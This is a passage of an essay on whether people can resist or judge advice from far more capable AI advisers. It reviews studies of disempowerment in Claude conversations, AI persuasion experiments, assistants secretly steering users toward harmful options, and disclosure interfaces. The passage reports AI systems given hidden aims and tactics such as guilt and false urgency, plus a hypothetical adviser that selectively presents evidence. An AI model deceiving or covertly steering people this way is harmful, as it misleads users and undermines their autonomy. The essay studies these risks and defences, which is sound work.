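Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, which they rated using a privacy-preserving tool. The four researchers, two of whom were at Anthropic, consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values or does afterwards, so they mainly rated the *potential* for each: whether the conversation could distort her beliefs, whether she handed over moral judgements, and whether she handed over decisions or actions that depended on her values.

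Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations (fewer than 1,500 in the sample). About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as a risk factor for disempowerment rather than a form of it. The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health, where people also want personal advice.

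Some of the patterns resemble the spiritual guide more than the therapist. Users called Claude "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Others asked it to write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and appeared to send them with little or no change. Claude also supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Sharma and colleagues found that some users regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers don't count deference as harmful in itself, since children reasonably defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to defer to others. They consider it disempowering if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't reflect the person's own values.

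The researchers also studied conversations on which users gave feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that period, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the mix of people who gave feedback may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Even a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

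If the same is true of messages that build reliance, Oberman's assumption that they reduce approval somewhat may be too optimistic. If they didn't reduce it, an adviser that gave any weight to the next round would keep sending them indefinitely. But a conversation that could disempower someone doesn't necessarily make her more reliant, so the ratings support this only indirectly.

These rates can't show how many people depend on an AI adviser. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so someone who asked one sensible question every day for two years, and could no longer decide anything without asking, would appear as several hundred harmless conversations. Their definition also covers only what happens to people and leaves out what an adviser could do to them, so the clear adviser's ten years of good answers would not count as disempowerment.

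### Whether domination is a different wrong

Someone who thinks manipulation depends on conduct could accept all this and still say it has nothing to do with manipulation. The kindly master doesn't manipulate his slaves by leaving them alone, and the clear adviser likewise hasn't manipulated the woman by answering her honestly. If the adviser dominates her, somebody should put checks on it or help her rely on it less, but it has no answer to retract or apologise for. Calling its advice manipulation would accuse it of something it hasn't done and class it with the steering adviser. Persuasive power is also a separate matter, because experiments on how well AI changes people's minds don't measure whether anyone can hold it to account.

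The objection is right about the word "manipulation", since Pettit defines manipulation as a way of interfering and domination as the power to interfere. But these definitions also connect the two, because an unchecked adviser's power to interfere with the woman is mainly a power to deceive or manipulate her. She can't tell from a single answer whether the adviser is steering her, so she has reason to want protection before it does anything wrong. She therefore has a legitimate complaint about her position even when she has no complaint about the advice.

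Dependence can also change how the same advice affects her. In the first year she reads the item-by-item comparison and weighs it. By the tenth she skips to the end to see which job comes out better. She now follows the advice without weighing its reasons, although every line is still true and relevant. The adviser can foresee this, and if it cares whether she sees her reasons, it will change its method, perhaps by first asking what she thinks. If it notices that she has stopped weighing the reasons and sends the comparison anyway because she will follow it, by Klenk's test it has begun to manipulate her.

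## Evidence on whether people can resist a stronger adviser

How much an unchecked adviser could do to the woman in the job case depends on how strongly its words can influence her. The argument that prediction turns every answer into manipulation assumes that she can't correct for this influence, but an adviser may also predict that nothing it says will change her mind. Better modelling can give an adviser irresistible influence only if the adviser can predict individuals well and its persuasion works because of those predictions.

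### Predicting one particular person

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure people's opinions before and after a conversation, which shows whether those opinions changed but not whether anyone could have predicted how much a particular person's would change. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in a small study, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They asked 76 people in the United States to rate one proposition and several related beliefs before and after talking with an AI persuader. They then reran the conversations with simulated people who had similar starting beliefs, and compared the results with the real participants' final beliefs. Their baseline was another participant who had started with roughly the same beliefs.

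The similar participant was a poor guide, with an average error of 0.151 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best simulation had an error of 0.143, and an ordinary language model playing the person had one of 0.145. The best simulation therefore improved on the similar participant by less than 0.01, and Moore and colleagues treat the result as a pilot. The simulations also had only a few of each person's starting beliefs to work from. An adviser with ten years of the woman's conversations would have far more information, so the result is only weak evidence about how well it could predict her.

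The best simulation represents a person as a small network of linked beliefs. For example, believing that short videos reduce attention spans makes the person more likely to think social media are making people stupid. The simulation adjusts these probabilities after each message. Another language model rated how human the transcripts seemed, giving this simulation 81 out of 100, real people 80, and the ordinary language model about 65. Yet the ordinary model was almost as accurate as this simulation in the prediction test, so a simulation can seem much more lifelike without predicting people much better.

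This matters if an adviser chooses its answer by testing it on a simulation of its client. Moore and colleagues tested simulated people against a script that only repeated that a proposition was true or false. In one case, an ordinary language model playing a person hardly moved when GPT-5 argued against letting governments censor the internet, but moved by 0.89 on the same 0 to 1 scale when the script kept saying the proposition was false. Across 27 propositions, the script ranked first or second of six persuaders against simulations of this kind, ahead of several leading AI models, but last against the network of beliefs. An adviser relying on the wrong simulation might conclude that the best way to get the woman to resign was to keep telling her that she should.

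### Limits that more intelligence would not remove

A far more capable adviser would presumably build better simulations of the person it advises, but an argument from chaos theory holds that some of that person's behaviour would remain unpredictable at any level of intelligence. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, the usual example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than guessing from local climate records.

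Suppose any error in the adviser's picture of the woman's mind doubles every hour. If the error starts at ε and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts log₂(Δ/ε) hours. Measuring her mind a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten hours, and a million times more precisely about twenty. Better reasoning can't recover information that the measurements didn't contain, and quantum physics rules out perfect measurements.

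The doubling time is invented. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions but not others, and nobody knows whether the whole brain can amplify a microscopic difference into a different decision about a job. If it can, no adviser could foresee with certainty how the woman will respond to every answer.

An adviser may not need that certainty. Someone who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next June can still say that June is usually drier than November, and the adviser in the job case has only ever worked from probabilities. The adviser also doesn't have to plan the whole conversation in advance. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but she can see where it is now and try to keep it away from the parts of the table where she would lose control. Similarly, the adviser can notice from the woman's reply that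 the remark about promotions has annoyed her, and choose its next sentence accordingly.

This works only while she keeps talking to it. If she closes the laptop and spends the weekend with her sister, the adviser can't correct for whatever her sister says. Chaos would therefore give more protection to someone who asks for advice once and then thinks it over than to someone who asks every night. She could also make her decision unpredictable by tossing a coin, but then she would no longer be basing it on her reasons.

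### AI against expert human persuaders

Persuasion experiments test influence directly, whether or not the persuader can predict anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, led by Kobi Hackenburg, is the largest comparison with skilled humans, covering four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the policy again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

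| Persuader | Average shift in agreement beyond the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they still lost. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average.

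Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans from the various groups. Just over half of the opponents who talked to the AI still did not support the policy, although the AI had been told to persuade them and they had no one else to consult.

Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A two-point shift that lasts for months after a 15-minute conversation is impressive and could matter in a close election, but it is much too small to suggest that the AI had taken control of anyone's opinions.

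In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The initial increase in donations shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they believe, but it doesn't show that AI can sway larger decisions, such as whether to leave a job.

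These participants were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger. The woman has consulted her adviser for years and may trust it much more, and its influence may not have time to fade between conversations. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or add to them. Either would matter more to her than the effect of a single chat.

### Knowing the person or knowing the subject

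If an adviser is persuasive because it models people well, information about the listener should make it much more persuasive. Many of the same researchers had tested this earlier in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, a range of language models and 707 political issues. They randomly varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much the models knew about the person.

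In one part of the study, the researchers came close to building the steering adviser. They trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models they tested, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial models such as GPT-4.5.

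The researchers personalised the persuasion by telling the persuader what the person thought about the issue and why, by training it on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party, or by giving all this information to the model that chose between replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that depend more on understanding the listener, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

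After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The later study found a smaller share, but it waited at least five months and used different models.

The quantity of information mattered most. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The later experiments against human experts are consistent with this. The AI made about 37 such claims in a conversation, but when it was held to human limits on length and speed, it made only about 12 and lost its lead. If its advantage came from understanding people, it should have kept some of it with fewer words.

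In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, and 78 per cent of the time otherwise. Inventing facts doesn't seem to explain the persuasion, though, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

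The best-known evidence that personalisation makes an adviser more persuasive comes from a debate experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to debate either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents had sociodemographic information about the participant. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a human without it. An increase of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance of agreeing more to 64.4 per cent.

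That comparison sets an informed AI against an uninformed human, so it changes two things at once. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal information isolates the information's effect. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. The information raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.9 per cent to a rise of 127.6 per cent, so the difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with either no benefit from the information or a large one, and Salvi and colleagues think the experiment was probably too small to settle the question.

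Other findings are just as mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that messages tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies, while messages tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. Misjudging a listener can therefore make a persuader less effective, even if judging her correctly helps little. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which researchers varied an AI's emotional language and apparent personality when it asked for donations. This changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on what they gave.

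These results count against the idea that today's AI persuades people mainly by knowing them, but the experiments don't test deep knowledge of a person. A persuader who has someone's age, party and one paragraph of opinion still doesn't know, for example, that her father's view sways her more than figures do. A persuader can also learn about a person from her replies, without being given a profile. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Part of that gain may come from adapting to the listener, but a conversation also takes longer and has room for more facts, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

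Making many claims may even substitute for predicting which one will persuade a particular listener. A longer list is more likely to include the argument that listener cares about, which could explain why more claims persuade more people. A persuader that doesn't know whether the woman worries most about money, her commute or her father can cover all three, while an adviser that knew could send only the sentence that mattered to her. If this explanation is right, modelling people accurately might make an adviser much more efficient and let it persuade people who would never read the whole list. But the data are equally compatible with each claim adding a little, or with people treating the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

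A better test would hold the number of claims constant and vary how much the AI knew about each person, from nothing to several years of messages. It would then measure a decision that mattered to them, and again some months later.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

The woman expects her adviser to help her, whereas participants in a debate expect their opponent to argue for one side. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied people who expected help. They asked 233 people to make hypothetical choices about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked to an AI assistant, and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, another secretly tried to steer people to a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

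In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the assistant that had a hidden aim, compared with 12.8 per cent with the helpful one. The financial results are less certain because the article gives two sets of figures, 61.4 and 28.3 per cent in the main results and 62.3 and 35.8 per cent in the abstract. The hidden aim raised the rate of harmful switches by about 33 percentage points on the first set and 27 on the second. These gaps are smaller than the 51 points invented for the job case, between the answers least and most likely to make the woman leave, but they show that large gaps of this kind are not purely imaginary.

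Yet the assistants didn't need special insight to achieve this, since the tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to do harm. That supports the view that the selection rule matters more than superior skill, at least when people come to an assistant for help and don't suspect it. Most participants found the steering assistants helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13 to 29 per cent of those who used one mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted.

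The choices had no real consequences, which may have made people more willing to trust the assistant. Participants also had to decide soon after the conversation, and the reported results cover only those decisions. Someone deciding whether to leave her job for a new firm could think about it overnight, call a former employee of that firm, or realize a week later that the adviser had never mentioned its debts.

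In Google DeepMind's tests for harmful manipulation, which used small real payments, Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, investments or health supplements. They told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt and false urgency. They gave another version only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the public policy conversations, and found them in 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies and 8.8 per cent of the second's.

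The results varied greatly by subject. In the investment task, both versions of the model were better than the cards at changing how people divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and at getting them to stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health task, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The cards were unusually effective in that task, and people found the model repetitive, perhaps because of its safety training. Results in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

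Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing. People may have noticed these appeals and resisted them, or the model may have used them more often on people who were already resisting. The researchers leave to future work the highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people, which is the form closest to the concern behind the argument.

### From an average effect to one person

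An average change in opinion can hide the people who resist. Moore and colleagues recorded participants' agreement after every message from the AI and used an algorithm to sort 84 of them by how their views changed. One group of 44 moved by about 4 points out of 100, and the other 40 moved by about 44 points. The average across all 84 is 23 points, which describes neither group. Those who moved tended to do so early and then drift part of the way back. Because the algorithm sorted people largely by how far they moved, some difference between the groups was inevitable, but the sorting did not guarantee that about half would barely move.

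Some other participants discussed decisions of their own, including whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. The AI shifted their views more than a control conversation did. These discussions are closer to the woman's situation than an argument about social media is, but the study measured how far participants agreed with a statement about the decision, not whether they quit their jobs.

An adviser that could perfectly model someone from the group of 44 might learn only that none of its arguments would work on her. Its influence would be irresistible only if it could find something that worked on nearly everyone, for nearly any choice it preferred, and that still worked after they had thought it over. None of these experiments found influence close to that. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the combined effect of the most persuasive model, training and instructions they had tried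 at 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

The experiments also don't rule out that people would be unable to resist a vastly superior adviser, because none of them tested one. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with a hundred times more computing power than the leading models of early 2025 would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive. They also mention theories that human psychology sets a hard limit to persuasion. But training the same model, GPT-4o, differently changed its persuasiveness by 3.5 points, so computing power alone doesn't reliably predict how persuasive later systems will be. The estimate is also based on conversations that lasted a few minutes, so it doesn't measure how much more persuasive an adviser would become after knowing someone for years.

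## Whether people can judge advice they could not have produced

Being able to resist advice helps the woman in the job case only if she can tell which advice to resist. If she ignored everything her adviser told her, she would lose the good advice along with the bad. She can't see the adviser's selection rule, but she might still recognise a bad answer.

People face the same difficulty with doctors and mechanics. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) says he believes that relativity physics is correct, but after a losing struggle with first-year calculus he suspects that he could never follow the evidence for it. He argues that his belief is still rational. A layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even if she couldn't understand them. Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig cites a physics article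 with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know where a given number in it came from.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. A layperson can raise objections, but she has to let the expert decide whether they are any good. The main exception is when she has grounds to suspect that the expert is lying, protecting colleagues or hoping for a particular outcome. These grounds matter more to her than to another expert, who could test the argument itself.

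That exception is especially important when the adviser is far more capable than the woman. Its ability makes it more likely to have good reasons for its beliefs, but not more likely to tell her what they are. The steering adviser may know she would be happier staying and still recommend the new firm. If she raised a sound objection, it could tell her the objection was mistaken. She therefore needs evidence of an adviser's honesty as well as its ability to defer to it rationally.

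### Evidence about the expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes a novice's attempt to settle the issue herself as extremely unpromising, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman instead lists five kinds of evidence about the experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

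A novice may be able to check only some of the claims in two experts' arguments, but she can still notice when one expert answers every point and the other has no reply. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, but he warns that speed and polish are poor evidence, since skilled debaters have them too. An adviser more capable than any human could probably win the argument from either side, so answering every point would show that it was more able than its opponent but would be little evidence that it was right.

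People may not pay much attention to the quality of an AI's reasons anyway. In an experiment on everyday moral dilemmas, Landes (2026) compared a language model that gave good reasons for its recommendation with one that gave none and one that gave absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons. Absurd reasons may have put people off, but a highly capable adviser would rarely give them.

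Agreement and credentials both depend on other experts, who can vouch only for answers they can assess. Professional bodies certify people who have mastered what existing experts consider fundamental. These bodies could test the adviser on questions with known answers, but they couldn't certify that it was right about questions nobody else can answer.

Evidence about an adviser's interests is more useful, because a novice can use it without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A patient who knows who funded a report can allow for this difference.

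But it may be that nobody is paying the adviser to steer the woman, so she would have no payment to discover. And if every adviser she could consult came from a company that profits from repeat visits, comparing their interests wouldn't help her choose. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what people should do when all the experts may have interests that conflict with theirs, or when nobody can tell which experts do.

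### What a track record shows

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can predict whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether a prediction was right. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether a repair worked. If an expert keeps getting such things right, a novice can infer that the expert knows something she doesn't. This evidence remains useful however wide the gap in ability, as long as the novice can observe the results.

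Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people use track records. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. In the first four conversations, an AI adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much people relied on the adviser.

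When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful adviser 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the helpful one 38 per cent, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw that it was wrong.

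A good record can also make people easier to mislead. In the first experiment, which gave feedback to 123 students, advisers that had been right four times were still persuasive when they argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation. Gorin's man relies on the same effect when he gives sound advice for two months before telling his enormous lie. The woman would learn more about her adviser's honesty from cases where it could have gained by misleading her but didn't. She may struggle to identify these cases if she doesn't know its goals.

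### Checking an answer and finding one

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a minute to check that 83 × 97 works. When checking is much easier than finding, a person can safely use an answer from someone far more capable, even someone dishonest. A mathematical proof may take years to find, but if its author writes it in a suitable formal language, a simple program can check every step. The reader still has to check that the theorem is the one she wanted proved.

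Suppose the woman instead asks whether she should marry her partner, Daniel. She can't check the answer line by line, and she may have to wait ten years to see how the marriage turns out. She will also see only one outcome, so if she is happy with him, she won't know whether she would have been happier alone or with someone else. The choice also changes the person judging it, since by then she may have children with Daniel and share many of his tastes.

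The advice may even be self-fulfilling. If the adviser tells her the marriage will last, she may work harder at it, whereas a warning might lead her to treat every argument as a sign that it is failing. The company could follow thousands of couples and compare those the adviser encouraged with those it discouraged. This might expose a very bad adviser, but couples who marry against advice may be unusually committed, so the comparison wouldn't be a fair test. The woman also wouldn't learn much from it about her own marriage.

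Most advice falls between these extremes. In the job case, she can look up her notice period, ask an accountant about the new firm's debts and find out next year whether the firm has survived, but she can't check a prediction that she would always regret staying. To help her judge its advice, an adviser could separate the parts she can check from the rest and tell her what she should see by June if it is right about the firm. Over time, this would give her the kind of feedback that mattered in Jones and colleagues' experiments. But checking reveals false statements more easily than omissions. She could confirm every line of an answer without discovering that it left out the firm's plan to close her office.

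### When a convincing argument stops being evidence

People who can't check a conclusion often judge it by how convincing the argument for it seems. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, Deller (2026) suggests that advanced AI could make this method unreliable. Deller argues that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that it plausibly won't be reliably truthful, because training it to be truthful is technically hard. If its highly persuasive arguments become common, people will have less warrant for the beliefs they form through argument, which Deller calls "pervasive undercutting defeat".

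*Undercutting defeat* means losing the support that a piece of evidence gave a belief, without gaining evidence that the belief is false. Suppose a father takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer shows 39 degrees. If he then finds that it also shows 39 in a glass of cold water, the reading no longer gives him a reason to think she has a fever, though she may still have one. By contrast, a reading of 37 from a better thermometer would be evidence that she has no fever.

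Arguments can lose their value as evidence in the same way. Suppose a speaker argues for true and false conclusions equally often, and convinces the woman of 90 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. If he convinces her of something, she should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent, confident that it is true. If a far more persuasive speaker convinces her of 90 per cent of the true conclusions and 85 per cent of the false ones, she should be only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.85), or about 51 per cent, confident, even though she finds his arguments just as convincing.

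The numbers are invented, and the first half of Deller's forecast hasn't come true yet, since today's AI has a measurable but moderate lead over expert human persuaders. But Jones and colleagues found that arguing for the truth gave persuaders only a limited advantage, which appeared when participants were already very confident in their answers but not when the adviser gave only a one-line hint.

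The problem also affects a truthful adviser if the woman can't distinguish it from the unreliable ones. She then has reason to doubt its arguments too, just as a shopkeeper who has seen many forged banknotes may doubt a genuine one. If she knows that the adviser argues only for conclusions it has good grounds to believe, its arguments remain good evidence, though it can still be mistaken.

An adviser can also argue for whichever conclusion it likes while being truthful in every sentence. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online post, suggests that AI persuasion may often work by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. If the steering adviser could have made an equally convincing case for staying, the fact that its case for leaving convinced the woman is poor evidence that she should leave. She can still believe what it told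 her about the pay and the debts, but undercutting defeat weakens the step from those facts to the recommendation.

Knowing this won't necessarily improve her judgement. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) considers what might happen if persuasive AI-written articles supported every side of a question. People might change their opinions more often and for worse reasons. They might avoid new arguments, out of humility or because of "ideological lock-in". Or sound arguments might win in the end. If the woman stopped listening to arguments altogether, both the steering adviser and the clear one would have less influence over her.

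### A second AI adviser

The woman could ask another AI the same question. Hardwig points out that someone who checks one expert by asking another still relies on experts. But asking a second AI can be worthwhile if it would probably notice the first one's mistakes.

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice has heard the guru, hearing a thousand followers agree gives her no further evidence. Goldman uses probability theory to show that another person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the original expert is right than when he is wrong.

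Suppose the woman thinks leaving and staying are equally likely to be better for her. Her adviser recommends leaving in 90 per cent of cases where leaving is better and in 10 per cent of cases where staying is better. After it recommends leaving, she should be 90 per cent confident that leaving is better. The table shows how confident she should be if another adviser then agrees.

| The other adviser | Chance that it agrees if leaving is better | Chance that it agrees if staying is better | Her confidence after both recommend leaving |
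|---|---|---|---|
| The same model under another name | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A model with some of the same errors | 90% | 50% | 94% |
| A model with independent errors | 90% | 10% | 99% |

Goldman notes that experts in the same field often share influences, even if they haven't copied each other. Models from different companies may share errors if they learned from much of the same text. Shared interests have the same effect. Two careers websites that both earn money when people change jobs may both advise someone to leave a job she should keep, even if their models have nothing in common.

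If the two advisers disagree, she could let them debate. The post about misaligned AIs warns that this would work only as well as AI debate works in general, which is uncertain, and that the AIs may not be able to catch each other's lies. The better debater might also win regardless of which adviser is right. It would probably help her more to ask the other adviser the same question before showing it the original answer, and then ask what that answer left out. If it tells her that the firm has announced an office closure, she can look up the announcement without having to decide which AI argues better.

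### Experiments on disclosure

Someone could also warn the woman that the adviser is trying to influence her. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a chat interface that gives such warnings during the conversation by labelling manipulative tactics, highlighting the words concerned, and explaining what the AI may be trying to achieve. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective, some with these warnings and some without.

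People who received the disclosures shifted their beliefs towards the AI's objective 78 per cent less. A 10-point shift without the disclosures, for example, would shrink to 2.2 points with them. They also considered the AI less reliable and less well-intentioned, and its advice more biased. People in this experiment could therefore largely correct for the AI's influence once they had the right information.

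The design of the disclosures seems to matter. In 12 preliminary interviews, people rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic and hidden incentive the interface had found, and some found it overwhelming. They paid more attention to short labels below individual messages. One person had felt that the AI was pushing them but hadn't known how, and said the labels made this feeling clearer. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosing a bias sometimes backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

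The result doesn't show that warnings help people tell good advice from bad. Every participant talked to an AI with a harmful objective, so distrust was always the right response. An interface that made people equally suspicious of the clear adviser would have reduced belief change in this experiment by just as much. The researchers also knew the AI's objective because they had set it, whereas somebody would have to discover the steering adviser's aim. The steering adviser's item-by-item comparison contains no flattery, false urgency or other tactic to label, so only disclosing its aim would help the woman.

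A simpler disclosure tells people only that they are dealing with an AI. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that AI was involved. This caution may not protect them much, since participants in one of Jones and colleagues' experiments trusted AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. The woman already knows that her adviser is an AI, and the clear adviser and the steering one would carry the same label.

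### Choosing to defer

Sometimes the woman will have no way to check the advice and no better adviser to consult. Suppose she can't judge whether the new firm's debts are manageable. She knows that nearly all of the adviser's forecasts about a dozen other firms came true, and she has found no sign that the adviser gains anything if she moves. She therefore accepts its view of the debts, but decides for herself how much risk she is willing to take.

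She hasn't weighed the evidence about the debts, but she has used her own judgement to decide whom to trust, and about what. Hardwig writes, "I can and do choose where to establish my intellectual autonomy", and argues that someone who tried to be independent about everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. A person can exercise autonomy by choosing when to defer, as when she hires a lawyer to read a lease so that she can spend her time choosing the flat.

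Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, defends a related view about moral persuasion. *Blunt deference* occurs when a speaker tells someone what to believe and why, without expecting her to appreciate the reason. In *subtle deference*, the speaker expects her to appreciate it but leaves her no room to argue back. Galley argues that rational persuasion can produce only the subtle kind, because it aims to get the listener to appreciate the reasons. Subtle deference may be disrespectful, but it doesn't prevent her from exercising her rational autonomy.

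This defence covers an adviser that explains the debts clearly and then becomes impatient with the woman's questions, but not one whose best reasons are too difficult for her to appreciate at all. Then she can defer rationally only on Hardwig's grounds, which require good reasons to trust the adviser.

Those reasons also have to keep affecting what she does. Her deference still depends on her own judgement if she would stop relying on the adviser after several bad forecasts, or after learning that the new firm had started paying it. The woman who has used the clear adviser for ten years and now skips to the last line may once have had equally good reasons, but she no longer notices whether they still hold. Many people may never have had such reasons, since Jones and colleagues' participants relied heavily on the AI before it had any track record. Flattery gives nobody a reason to trust an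 adviser's judgement, yet it was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion in those experiments.

How much she can reasonably hand over depends on the question. She might let a reliable adviser work out how Daniel's student loans would affect a joint mortgage. But Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and whether she wants to spend her life with Daniel is only partly a question of evidence. An adviser might predict her answer correctly, but she would still have to decide whether to marry Daniel.
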